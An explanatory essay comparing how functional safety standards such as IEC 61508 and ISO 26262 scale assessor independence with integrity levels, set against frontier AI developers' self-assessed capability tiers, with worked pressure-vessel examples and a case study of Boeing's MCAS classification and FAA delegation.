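# Who assesses safety: independence requirements in functional safety standards and self-assessed capability tiers at frontier AI developers

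## Integrity levels, capability tiers and the question of who assesses

Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. Examples of such systems include the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, railway signals and a car's electronic steering. International standards grade these systems by how much depends on them, and call for a safety assessor who is more independent of the people who did the work as the grade rises. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, have graded their models by dangerous abilities and attached stronger safeguards to the higher grades. They mostly decide for themselves which grade a model has reached and whether its safeguards are good enough.

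The parent of the functional safety standards is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, traces it to doubts among many safety professionals about using programmable controllers for plant shutdown logic. Before the 1980s, plants used electromechanical relays, which engineers knew well and found fairly easy to check. Software was harder to inspect, easy to alter, and could hide a fault for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. The industry responded with IEC 61508 in 1998, and other sectors based their own standards on it, including IEC 61511 for process plants and ISO 26262 for road vehicles. The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010, and the 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date of the next one.

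### Safety integrity levels

In a chemical plant, for example, a reaction may build up pressure inside a vessel. The flammable contents under pressure are the hazard, meaning a potential source of harm. The plant's ordinary control system usually keeps the pressure within limits. In case it doesn't, a separate sensor measures the pressure, a small computer compares the reading with a limit, and a valve shuts off the feed if the pressure passes that limit. This automatic shutoff is a safety function. Its risk reduction is how many times rarer it makes a rupture.

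The four safety integrity levels (SILs) specify how dependable a safety function must be. For a low-demand function, which has to act less than once a year on average, each level corresponds to a range for the average probability that the function fails when needed.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | In other words |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | one failure in 10 to 100 demands |
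| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | one failure in 100 to 1,000 demands |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | one failure in 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | one failure in 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

A parallel table gives rates in dangerous failures per hour for functions that act more often or all the time. SIL 4 is rare. Some industries rule it out as unrealistic to build and operate, though many railway signalling functions meet it.

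Suppose the pressure in the vessel rises out of control once every two years, and the company will tolerate a rupture no more than once in 400 years. The shutdown function may then fail on at most one demand in 200, a probability of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 range.

The required SIL changes with the assumptions. If the company will tolerate a rupture only once in 4,000 years, the same function may fail on only one demand in 2,000, a probability of 0.0005, and it needs SIL 3. If the vessel also has a mechanical relief valve, and the engineers credit it with preventing nine ruptures in ten, the shutdown function needs only SIL 2 again. The sensor, computer and feed valve are the same in both cases. The SIL depends on three estimates: how often the pressure runs away, how rare a rupture has to be, and how much the relief valve reduces the risk. IEC 61508 leaves those estimates to its users.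 The draft of the third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), specifies no SIL for any particular function and mandates no method for determining one, though it offers a framework and example techniques.

A SIL applies to one safety function, not to the plant or, strictly, to the feed valve. Manufacturers do sell components with "SIL certificates", but these show that the product conforms to IEC 61508.

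A SIL is also more than a probability. Engineers can estimate how often worn parts fail, but according to the IEC draft, the probability of "systematic" failures, such as those caused by specification mistakes or software bugs, generally cannot be calculated. For these failures, the standard sets requirements for hardware architecture, software development, procedures and tools, which are stricter for higher SILs. A company that has met all of them may claim the target for its function. So a claim of SIL 3 is partly a claim about how people worked. Testing the valve cannot settle that, so somebody has to review the evidence and make a judgement.

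Cars use a different scale, defined in ISO 26262. Engineers consider each hazard in different driving situations and rate how badly people would be hurt (severity), how often a car is in that situation (exposure) and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm (controllability). A lookup table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A, the lowest, to D, the highest, or into QM ("quality management") if no ASIL is needed. The hazard gets the highest level found across all the situations.

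A study of steer-by-wire systems from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, applies the table to a car that steers itself unintentionally at 100 to 130 km/h on a country road and meets oncoming traffic. The case received the highest rating on all three counts, which gives ASIL D. If the swerve had been rated "simply controllable", the result would have been ASIL B. The ratings do not include the failure rate of any component. The Volpe Center, also part of the US transport department, lists this separation of risk from failure rates among the strengths of ISO 26262 over IEC 61508. An ASIL still places demands on engineering. In the steering study, ASIL D led to a requirement that the system prevent unintended self-steering under all operating conditions.

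### Capability tiers

A capability tier is a level of model ability at which a frontier developer's safety policy requires stronger safeguards. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have such policies. Anthropic calls its tiers AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Google DeepMind uses the term "critical capability levels". *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists Google DeepMind's levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research.

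Anthropic's October 2024 policy included a threshold for stricter safeguards. According to AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, models at the time needed ASL-2 safeguards, and a model with higher-risk capabilities, such as developing chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, needed ASL-3 safeguards. A later version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below the existing thresholds for ASL-2 to remain appropriate. The company could also deploy a model that had passed a threshold if it had put the ASL-3 safeguards in place and done a follow-up assessment. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy. The contents of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, centre on risk reports, with notes on ASLs in an appendix.

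A SIL specifies how dependable a protective function must be, whereas a capability tier describes what the model itself can do, and therefore how dangerous it is. ASL-3 can be mistaken for a sort of SIL 3 because both belong to short numbered scales with heavier demands near the top. In the chemical plant, the counterpart of the tier would be a statement of what the vessel contains, how much, and at what pressure. For an AI developer, the counterpart of the SIL would be the dependability it demands of safeguards such as the filters that stop a model from answering questions about weapons, or the security that keeps thieves from copying it.

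Anthropic's labels straddle this line, since "ASL-3" names a set of safeguards while a separate "Capability Threshold" sets off the need for them. It helps to keep three claims apart. A developer may claim that a model can help someone build a weapon, that the model therefore needs certain safeguards, and that those safeguards are in place and work. Only the claim about what the model needs resembles a SIL. (The vocabulary holds a trap here. "Systematic capability" in IEC 61508 concerns what the protective equipment has achieved, as against the SIL that the function requires. It has nothing to do with the abilities of anything hazardous.)

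The order of work also differs. Under IEC 61508, engineers analyse the hazard and allocate the SIL before they design the function. A developer can forecast a model's capabilities, but the firm evidence comes from testing a model that already exists. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises a related practice in AI safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. It argues that these cases tend to justify a model at the point of deployment on the ground that the developer could find nothing wrong with it, whereas aerospace systems are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The paper is about safety cases, but capability tiers raise a similar concern. If the tests fail to reveal an ability that the model has, the model is placed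 in too low a tier and gets weaker safeguards.

Capability tiers also lack a common scale. The SIL 2 range is the same in every plant that applies IEC 61508, but developers' thresholds differ substantially from one company to the next. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, find that outsiders therefore have trouble verifying whether a model has crossed a threshold or comparing what the companies require. For misuse of AI in cyber and biological attacks, they propose deriving shared thresholds from expected harm, which would bring the tiers much closer to the reasoning about the pressure vessel. For AI that automates AI research, they base the threshold on the observed rate of AI progress instead. Regulators have sometimes avoided measuring capability at all. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, the EU's AI Act presumes that a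 general-purpose model presents systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. Anyone with the training records can calculate that number, but it is only a proxy for what the model can do.

### Verification, validation, audit, assessment and certification

Engineers use separate terms for several kinds of checking that everyday speech doesn't distinguish. The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Assessments* (2019), a guide from a British industry group, gives the IEC 61508 definitions of the first four terms below.

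Verification confirms that the output of one phase meets the requirements for that phase, as when a colleague checks the wiring drawings against the design. Validation demonstrates that the whole system meets its safety requirements specification, for instance by feeding a false high-pressure signal to the installed system and timing the valve's response. An audit examines whether people follow the safety procedures and whether those procedures suit their purpose, but not whether the system achieves functional safety. An assessment uses evidence to judge the functional safety that the system achieves. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) quotes the international definition of certification as "third-party attestation", which means a formal statement by an outside body that a product, process, system or person meets specified requirements.

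Assessment is the widest of these because it also covers whether the requirements themselves are complete, consistent and sufficient. Suppose the specification gives the feed valve ten seconds to close, and the valve closes in nine. It passes validation, but if the reaction can burst the vessel in six seconds, the plant is still unsafe, and the assessor's job is to catch this. According to The 61508 Association, assessors commonly find specifications incomplete, and the speed of response is one of the typical gaps. The guide also cites a finding from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that specification errors caused almost half of serious hazardous incidents. At the end, the assessor recommends acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection.

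Commercial bodies issue certificates, and the IEC does not. Lundteigen names exida and the German TÜV companies as the best known of these bodies. In the ISO vocabulary reproduced in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, an organisation that attests to its own conformity makes a "declaration". A developer that announces that its model meets its own policy has therefore made a declaration, however careful the work behind it. The term "third party" can also include part of the same company. In *Programmable Electronic Mining Systems*, guidance for American mines that draws on IEC 61508, Sammarco and Fries (2003) count a division or subsidiary as a third party if its management and resources are separate.

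Developers and outside evaluators run tests to find out what a model can do, and none of the five words quite fits those tests. The tests produce evidence, but assessment begins when someone judges what that evidence shows, and it matters a great deal whether that person built the model.

Someone has to decide whether the feed valve needs SIL 2 or SIL 3, and someone has to verify that the finished function meets that level. Similarly, someone has to assign a model to a tier, and someone has to verify that the safeguards for that tier exist and work. Different people can do these two jobs, and a rigorous check of the safeguards does little good if the level was set too low.

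## How IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 match assessors to integrity levels

IEC 61508 calls for someone independent to judge whether engineers have built a safety function to its required SIL. Clause 8 of Part 1 contains the rules for this functional safety assessment and a table that matches the assessor's independence to the SIL. ISO 26262 has a similar table for cars. Neither standard requires an assessor from an outside company, even at its highest level.

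### The procedure in clause 8

The procedure dates from the first edition, and IEC set it out in the 1997 final draft. It begins with appointing one or more assessors, but the draft doesn't specify who appoints them. In a process plant it is usually the operating company or a contractor acting for it. *Functional Safety Assessments*, a page by Yokogawa, which makes plant control systems and also sells assessments, notes that the end user may subcontract any phase of the safety work but keeps the final responsibility. For mining machines, Sammarco and Fries leave the assessment plan to the manufacturer, the system integrator or the end user, and ideally to all of them together. One of these parties usually picks the assessor, and all of them would like the assessment to go well.

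An assessment needs a plan before it starts. The plan names the assessors and states their competence, their level of independence, the scope, the resources and the expected outputs. The assessors and the managers responsible for functional safety in the phases under assessment must all approve it. An assessor can therefore refuse a plan that leaves out half the software, and the managers can refuse one they find too broad. The assessors are already in place by the time anyone approves their stated level of independence.

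Under the 1997 text, the assessors must have access to everyone involved in any phase of the safety work, and to all relevant information and equipment. For the pressure vessel, the assessor could question the engineer who estimated how often the pressure runs away, read the controller's program and inspect the feed valve. The assessment also covers the engineers' tools, such as the compiler that translates the program into machine code, because a faulty tool can introduce a fault into a correct design. How closely the assessor examines a tool depends on how much it could affect safety.

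Yokogawa says an assessment in a process plant should confirm at least that the engineers have carried out all the verifications, everyone involved was competent, the system meets its safety requirements specification, the documents are complete and up to date, and no safety problems remain open. Much of this is paperwork, but Sammarco and Fries also have the assessor select verification and validation tests and watch them. They limit each assessment to one system in one application, such as a particular model of coal-cutting machine at a particular mine. An assessor may reuse earlier results for a similar machine but must assess the effect of any changes.

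Assessments are meant to take place throughout the project, either after each phase or after several phases together. Each one covers the work done since the last and whether the company has acted on earlier recommendations. Whatever the schedule, an assessment must take place before the hazards are present, which for the vessel means before any flammable material goes in. IEC 61511, the process industry's version of the standard, provides for assessments at five stages, and Yokogawa gives the third, before start-up, as the minimum.

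Starting the assessment earlier has practical benefits. Sammarco and Fries describe an optional preliminary assessment, which they recommend at SIL 2 and highly recommend at SIL 3, because discovering a wrongly assigned SIL at the end can force costly rework. *A Closer Look at Clause 8 of IEC 61508-1* (2026), by a consultant at the testing and certification company Intertek, describes organisations that notice a problem with their assessors' independence only when the assessors are already part of the project teams and the reporting lines are fixed. It also says that companies often carry an arrangement that was acceptable at SIL 2 over to a SIL 3 project, where it may not be.

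The assessor's verdict (acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection) is a recommendation, and clause 8 doesn't give the assessor the power to keep a plant closed. Under the mining guidance, a useful report gives the SILs that the evidence supports and those it doesn't, the exact versions of the documents examined, the assessors' names and affiliations, and the actions that would change the result to an acceptance. The system's supplier has to resolve those actions, so the assessor doesn't have to design a repair and then judge it.

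A safety assessment can become outdated because software and the way a mine uses a machine are both easy to change. Sammarco and Fries highly recommend a follow-up every year for SIL 2 and SIL 3 systems in mines, and every six months for SIL 3, by someone at least as independent as the first assessor had to be.

### Independent persons, departments and organizations

IEC 61508 has three degrees of independence. Sammarco and Fries define all three, though they call the highest "third party".

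An independent person is separate from the activities in the phase under assessment and has no direct responsibility for them. In the vessel project, this could be an instrument engineer at the next desk who has only worked on other plants. The definition doesn't rule out someone who shares a manager with the people responsible for those activities or, read literally, someone who worked on a different phase of the same project.

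An independent department is separate from the departments responsible for the activities in that phase. If the engineering department designed the shutdown function, the company's inspection department might qualify.

An independent organization is separate from the people responsible for the work "by management and other resources", which means it has its own managers and doesn't depend on the project for things like staff and budget.

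A separately managed body inside the company can count as an "organization". According to a note in the 1997 draft, a company may use its own people if they are skilled in risk assessment and safety-related systems, and if their management and other resources are separate from those of the main developers. IEC gave the same guidance in a 2005 text for users of the standard, which the equipment maker Omron reprints in *Is There Any Correlation Between The Level Of Independence Required*. A large chemical group with a safety division under its own director could therefore assess its own SIL 4 function.

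The note has the opposite effect on small companies, which may have to hire an outside assessor even at SIL 1. If all eight engineers at a firm worked on the project, for example, the firm has no independent person to assess it.

The note does not specify how far up the company the separation must go. Two divisions with separate managers still have the same chief executive, who may have promised customers a start-up date. An outside firm does not report to that executive, although it does work for a client.

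### The independence table

In the 2010 edition's table in IEC 61508, as Yokogawa quotes and explains it, SIL 2 and SIL 3 each have two possible minimum levels of independence for the assessor, labelled X1 and X2.

| Highest SIL | Minimum under X1 | Minimum under X2 |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | independent person | (no separate entry) |
| SIL 2 | independent person | independent department |
| SIL 3 | independent department | independent organization |
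| SIL 4 | independent organization | (no separate entry) |

For SIL 1 and SIL 4, the table marks the minimum required degree of independence with a plain X. A Y marks a degree as insufficient. An independent person is insufficient for SIL 3, and both an independent person and an independent department are insufficient for SIL 4. These labels are firmer than those of 1997, when the corresponding entries were "highly recommended" and "not recommended" and a company that departed from them was supposed to explain why. A companion table covers the other phases, including the hazard analysis, and is based on how many people a failure could hurt.

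How independent the assessor must be depends on the system's highest-integrity safety function. If one controller runs twenty SIL 1 functions and a single SIL 3 function, its assessor must meet the independence requirement for SIL 3.

Only one of X1 and X2 applies to a given project. Yokogawa explains the SIL 2 entry as meaning that an independent person can do the assessment but a department is preferable. The 1997 rules were stricter, because they classed the lower degree of independence as "not recommended" when the project's circumstances called for the higher one.

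In the 1997 draft, five factors count in favour of X2: a lack of experience with similar designs, greater complexity, a more novel design, more novel technology, and less standardised design features. Sammarco and Fries add a lack of service history. None of these factors has a threshold or a weight, so two companies could reach different answers about the same system. Where no sector standard settles the matter, the company should at least record its reasons.

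Suppose the vessel's shutdown function needs SIL 2, as in the original example, and the company has installed the same sensor, controller and valve at six other plants. The program only compares one reading with one limit. Every factor then favours X1, so a colleague who did not work on the project may assess the function.

Suppose the company replaces the pressure gauge with a new optical sensor, and the controller decides when to close the valve by combining readings from a dozen instruments. The function must still fail on no more than one demand in 200, so it still needs SIL 2. Nobody at the company has built anything similar, and the program is much harder to check, so X2 applies and the assessment moves to another department.

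If the company will tolerate a rupture only once in 4,000 years, the function needs SIL 3, and an engineer from the same department can no longer assess either design. Another department may assess the familiar design, but the version with the optical sensor needs an independent organization, which could be an outside assessor or the chemical group's own safety division.

These examples apply IEC 61508 directly, but sector standards with their own rules take precedence over clause 8. A real chemical plant would normally follow IEC 61511, which does not scale the assessor's independence with the integrity level. It requires the assessment team for a new system to include at least one senior, competent person from outside the project's design team. The American mining guidance does scale independence with integrity level, but it stops at SIL 3, where its table marks both an independent department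 and a third party as "highly recommended".

Manufacturers often use more independent assessors than the minimum required. Gofore's *Understanding IEC 61508* (2025), a consultancy's introduction, notes that components developed under the standard frequently undergo assessment by third parties such as the TÜV companies. This makes commercial sense because a manufacturer can sell the same component in several industries, and customers unfamiliar with its inspection department may well have heard of TÜV. Intertek offers to serve as the independent organization for "SIL 3 and above", though the table allows another department to assess some of those SIL 3 projects.

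### Steps I0 to I3 in ISO 26262

The automotive rules are in the safety management part of ISO 26262, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), under the heading "confirmation measures". 42HOW's *EPB System Functional Safety Note (19)*, part of a Chinese series on electronic parking brakes, distinguishes three kinds. In a confirmation review, someone checks an important document, such as the safety plan, against the standard. In a functional safety audit, someone checks whether the project followed the required processes. In a functional safety assessment, the assessor uses the results of both and also judges whether the safety measures are suitable and effective. On a simple project, one exercise can cover all three.

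The timing resembles that of IEC 61508. The company must plan the assessment no later than the start of system-level development. The assessor carries it out as the design progresses and finishes before the company releases the product for production.

ISO 26262 defines four degrees of independence. The table shows what each degree means and the ASIL at which it applies to the functional safety assessment.

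| Step | Who does the checking | Assessment at this step |
|---|---|---|
| I0 | the check is advisable but optional; if it happens, a different person does it | ASIL B |
| I1 | a different person must do it | none |
| I2 | a person from a different team, with a different direct superior | ASIL C |
| I3 | a person from a different department or organization | ASIL D |

ISO 26262 does not require an assessment at ASIL A. I1 is missing from the assessment column because the standard uses it for reviews of individual documents at the lower ASILs. Reviews of the hazard analysis follow a stricter rule.

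I3 requires the assessor to be independent of the department responsible for the work in management, resources and release authority. The assessor can still work for the same company. For example, a carmaker's central safety department can assess an ASIL D steering system developed by another department if it has its own managers and resources and the other department doesn't control its release decisions.

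IEC 61508 defines an independent organization by its management and other resources. ISO 26262 usefully adds release authority, which concerns the decision that assessors may obstruct. An assessor with a separate manager and budget could still be in a weak position if that manager had already agreed to a date for putting the car on sale.

I2 requires the assessor to have a different direct superior from the designers, whereas the lower end of the IEC 61508 scale lets an independent person share a boss with them. An ASIL C assessment therefore has some protection from the project's chain of command even when everyone works in one department.

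ISO 26262 is also stricter about exceptions. A company that claims compliance must meet every requirement unless it has tailored its safety activities so that the requirement doesn't apply, or has a rationale for accepting non-compliance. That rationale must be evaluated under the standard's rules. Under the 1997 draft of IEC 61508, a company was only expected to write down its reasons for using a less independent assessor.

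How independent the assessor must be depends on the ASIL. The steer-by-wire system, at ASIL D, needs an assessor with I3 independence. If a change in one of the three ratings had put the swerve at ASIL B, the assessment would be optional, and the company could use an assessor from the same team.

### Railways and aircraft

EN 50128, the long-standing European standard for railway software, requires an assessor from outside the supplier by default. The safety authority may accept one from within the supplier's or the customer's organisation, so a public body makes a decision that IEC 61508 leaves to the company. DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, grades software from Level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to Level E, where a failure has no effect on safety. At higher levels it increases the number of independent checks rather than how independent the checker must be. It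 requires independence for 30 of the 71 objectives at Level A, 18 of 69 at Level B, 5 of 62 at Level C and 2 of 26 at Level D. For most of these, the checker only has to be someone other than the author, and a colleague on the same project can qualify. Certification adds more independence, because the aviation authority or its delegate must approve the result.

### What the third edition changes

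The independence tables in IEC 61508 have so far covered assessment. The 1997 draft left the degree of independence for verification to sector standards, suggesting only project size, complexity and novelty as factors. IEC's 2025 draft of the third edition adds an Annex B on independence, with one table for verification, one for validation, and one for audit and assessment. The annex is normative, so anyone who claims to follow the standard must follow it too.

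In the vessel project, the colleague who checks the wiring drawings and the engineer who tests the installed system with a false pressure signal would both have to meet a minimum level of independence, as the assessor already must. The draft also has a separate clause on functional safety audits.

This helps because assessors rely heavily on records of earlier checks and cannot repeat every test themselves. If the designers verified their own drawings and validated their own system, even a very independent assessor would be reading evidence that came entirely from the people under assessment.

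The final text also makes the requirements on people's competence more detailed and clarifies how the standard applies to artificial intelligence. The vote on it closed on 13 November 2026. No result has appeared, and IEC's catalogue still lists the edition as in development, so the 2010 table remains current.

### The reasoning and evidence behind the scales

Clause 8 doesn't explain why another department is enough for a familiar SIL 3 design, or why SIL 4 needs an independent organization. IEC comes closest to an explanation in the introduction to the 2010 edition, where it bases the requirements for systematic faults on "experience and judgement from practical experience gained in industry". The independence table probably has a similar basis, since independent assessment is largely a way to catch such faults, for instance mistakes in a specification.

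In its foreword, the IEC describes its technical decisions as expressing "as nearly as possible, an international consensus of opinion" among the national committees. Sammarco and Fries describe safety standards more favourably, as collections of lessons from deaths, injuries and near misses that an industry new to programmable equipment can borrow. Both descriptions can be true, because a committee of experienced engineers may well know that self-checking fails, without having measured how much better an outside organization does than another department.

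Intertek's consultant offers a reason for requiring more independence at higher integrity levels. As the risk grows, the assessment needs stronger protection against "self-confirmation bias" as well as technical error. For example, a designer who believes that the reaction takes twelve seconds to burst the vessel, when it takes six, will specify a closing time of ten seconds and see nothing wrong with it on a second reading. Intertek sells independent assessments, so it has an interest in this argument, but the argument is reasonable.

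It explains the first step of the scale better than the later ones. The engineer at the next desk didn't write the specification and has no attachment to the figure of twelve seconds, so requiring an assessor from another department or organization needs further reasons. Engineers who trained together may have learned the same wrong figure. Engineers with the same manager also share a deadline, and may find it awkward to delay the project. An assessor under separate management has less reason to worry about the deadline but may still have learned the wrong figure, which could come from a textbook used throughout the industry.

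Because of the five factors behind X2, the level of independence required reflects how little is known about the system as well as how much depends on it. Years of operation at six plants will already have exposed many of the mistakes in a familiar design. A new design has no such history, and the assessor is one of the last people who could find a mistake before it causes an accident.

The table doesn't account for the fact that a more independent assessor may know less about the plant. An engineer on the same team might know that the valve tends to stick in cold weather and that the maintenance team dislikes the test procedure, while an outsider starts from the documents. Clause 8 partly compensates for this by requiring competent assessors and giving them access to all the people and equipment. A more independent assessment could still easily be worse if the company grants that access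 grudgingly or hires an assessor who doesn't understand the chemistry.

The table would be hard to test against accident records. If 1,000 plants each had a SIL 3 shutdown function that had to act once every two years and failed on one demand in 2,000, together they would have 500 demands a year and one failure about every four years. If outside organizations assessed half of the plants and in-house departments the other half, each group would average two or three failures in twenty years. Even if one kind of assessor halved the failure rate, random variation could hide the difference.

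A more practical experiment would be to plant errors in a specification, give it to colleagues, other departments and outside firms, and count how many errors each finds. This would measure how well they find faults, but not how willing they are to report them when a launch is at stake. Clause 8 cites no experiment of either kind. There are good reasons to think that a more dangerous or less familiar system needs a more independent assessor, but the committee used its judgement to decide exactly where to place the steps.

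## Who checks that the level was set correctly

When the assessor's independence depends on the integrity level, anyone who sets the level too low also gets a less independent assessor. Suppose the vessel's engineers estimate that the pressure runs away once every twenty years, when it actually does so once every two. If the company tolerates a rupture once in 400 years, the shutdown function may fail on one demand in 20, a probability of 0.05, and it needs only SIL 1. A colleague in the same department may then assess it, even if the design is so new that SIL 2 would have required an assessor from another department. If the function fails as often as its specification allows, the vessel will rupture about once every 40 years.

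A colleague is supposed to question the estimate but may be reluctant to, because underestimating the risk saves the project money. A lower safety integrity level has lighter requirements. Even an honest team with a deadline may prefer the more convenient of two defensible estimates, and a frontier developer deciding on a model's tier has a similar temptation. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both address this with a separate rule for the analysis that sets the level.

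### Consequence classes in IEC 61508

The SIL-based table applies only to the phase when engineers design and build the safety function. Its companion, Table 4 in IEC's 1997 text, covers the hazard and risk analysis, the allocation of SILs, validation, operation and later modifications. It has four classes for the harm that would follow if the safety function failed when needed.

| Class | Typical consequence | Minimum assessor |
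|---|---|---|
| A | minor injury, such as a temporary loss of function | independent person |
| B | serious permanent injury to one or more people, or one death | independent person or department |
| C | death of several people | independent department or organization |
| D | very many people killed | independent organization |

In classes B and C, the same five factors that separate X1 from X2, such as novelty and complexity, decide between the two assessors.

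If a rupture could kill several workers, the vessel is in class C. Someone from another department, at least, must then assess the hazard analysis, even though the mistaken estimate has put the shutdown function at SIL 1. If the design is unfamiliar, an independent organization must do it. The estimate of how often the pressure runs away does not affect who checks the analysis.

A company can still understate the consequence. Under a note to the table, users are to define the classes themselves beforehand, in line with good practice in their sector, and the descriptions above are only "typical" examples. The table gives no number for "several" deaths. An operator who assumes that only one person is ever near the vessel arrives at class B, where a colleague may be independent enough to do the assessment. An outsider can check that assumption fairly easily by counting the people on a shift,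 but can't confirm by inspection that a reaction runs away once in twenty years.

The check may also come late. If a company assesses several phases together, the assessor may first see the SIL after the valve has been installed.

### The review of the hazard analysis in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 requires a reviewer with I3 independence, from another department or organization, to review the hazard analysis whatever ASIL it produces. This reviewer can object if a team rates a swerving car "simply controllable". That rating could otherwise make the safety assessment of the team's own work optional.

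According to 42HOW, the reviewer checks the document's correctness, completeness, consistency and adequacy against the standard. The review can start once the analysis is complete and must finish before production begins. But a reviewer could confirm that every rating has a recorded reason without knowing whether ordinary drivers can control the car.

The flat rule takes more effort for trivial hazards than the IEC's classes do, but it gives a company no consequence class to understate. Under both standards, the maker still proposes the level, and the reviewer starts from an analysis that already includes it, written by the people who know the system best. Neither standard calls for a second team to repeat the analysis from scratch.

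### How Boeing classified MCAS

In civil aviation, a public regulator oversees the manufacturer, but it did not catch a wrong classification on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The fullest account is *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic majority staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher, which changed how it handled in some manoeuvres. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed the wings meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS used only one such sensor at a time, and in both crashes that sensor gave a false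 reading, so MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly.

Aircraft engineers grade a failure by its effects as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. The grade determines how improbable the failure must be and how thoroughly they have to analyse it. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a team from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, lists the grades for MCAS. A malfunction of MCAS counted as hazardous, with a maximum probability of one in ten million. Loss of the function counted as minor, with a maximum probability of one in a thousand, and the rules did not require a calculation for minor failures.

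Boeing also took credit for the probability that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope, which it put at one in a thousand. MCAS could then malfunction with a probability of one in ten thousand and still meet the target. The review team called this approach non-standard because it believed the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests. Much like the credit for the vessel's relief valve, this credit did not change the grade but made the requirement on the equipment a thousand times weaker.

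The rating for MCAS relied on Boeing's assumption that a crew would recognise a false activation and respond correctly within four seconds. Insurance Journal (2020) reported that this assumption led to a less critical rating, which let Boeing avoid more complex safety assessments. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, or a little over one degree in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to handle.

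The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies to support the four-second response time. The figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. In a NASA study, airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they expected the event. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a false activation in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing recorded this in internal documents but, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, never told the FAA.

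A catastrophic rating would probably have ruled out the single sensor, since under FAA guidance no single component failure should cause a catastrophe. An assessor requirement based on the consequences of failure, as in the IEC's Table 4, would have been harder to avoid. Loss of an airliner belongs in class D, and a company could put the failure in another class only by arguing that pilots would always recover.

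### What the regulator had delegated

The FAA can authorise a manufacturer's own employees to make certification findings on its behalf. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office overseeing it had 45 staff, including 24 engineers. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the 737 MAX's certification plans to the unit, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of the 91 plans.

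The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving the two safety assessments that covered MCAS, according to findings by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) quoted by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. In December 2016 the FAA delegated approval of one to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected the other because some information needed correcting, and at the same time delegated approval of the corrected version. It certified the aircraft two months later.

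*Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*, a 2021 audit by the Department of Transportation's inspector general, concluded that the structure of the unit to which the FAA delegated this work did not ensure adequate independence. A Reuters report on the audit, carried by Aviacionaldia, describes cases in which the same engineer worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA. That engineer would not meet even the IEC's lowest requirement, which is assessment by an independent person. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on the unit's members. It also found that each of Boeing's system teams did both the design and the related safety assessment, and it could not identify an independent group coordinating the safety analysis.

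Boeing also had a large say in what the FAA looked at. The audit found that the FAA relies on the manufacturer to identify significant changes, and that Boeing did not identify MCAS as one (quoted in Gates, 2021, *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*). In 2013 a group of Boeing employees noted that if they emphasised MCAS as a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". They decided to describe it externally as an addition to the existing speed trim system, and a Boeing employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. None of the 88 issue papers on the MAX, which set out questions for Boeing and the FAA to settle, dealt specifically with MCAS.

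This is under-classification through understating novelty rather than severity. It can also happen under IEC 61508, because the company decides whether its own design is novel enough for X2.

### How MCAS grew after the first assessment

MCAS originally acted only at higher speeds and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled poorly near stalls at lower speeds, Boeing extended MCAS to those speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS moved the stabilizer at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would reach the old limit in about two seconds and the new one in about nine. A pilot who took ten seconds to react would face a stabilizer about four times as far out of position as under the old limit.

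Boeing analysed Revision C of the MCAS software requirements, which contained only the high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the software after Revision C.

Boeing left the assessment unchanged because it considered high speed the critical case, so the low-speed addition seemed to need no new analysis. It also concluded that several false activations were no worse than one, because the crew would return the aircraft to trim after each. Both were judgements about severity by the company that would have had to do the extra work, and the second relied on the same untested assumption about pilots.

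Several other things went without reassessment:

- Boeing did not update the certification plans to describe MCAS at low speeds.
- It did not evaluate all the alarms that a faulty sensor would set off along with MCAS, which the NTSB considered important because several alarms at once can slow a crew's response.
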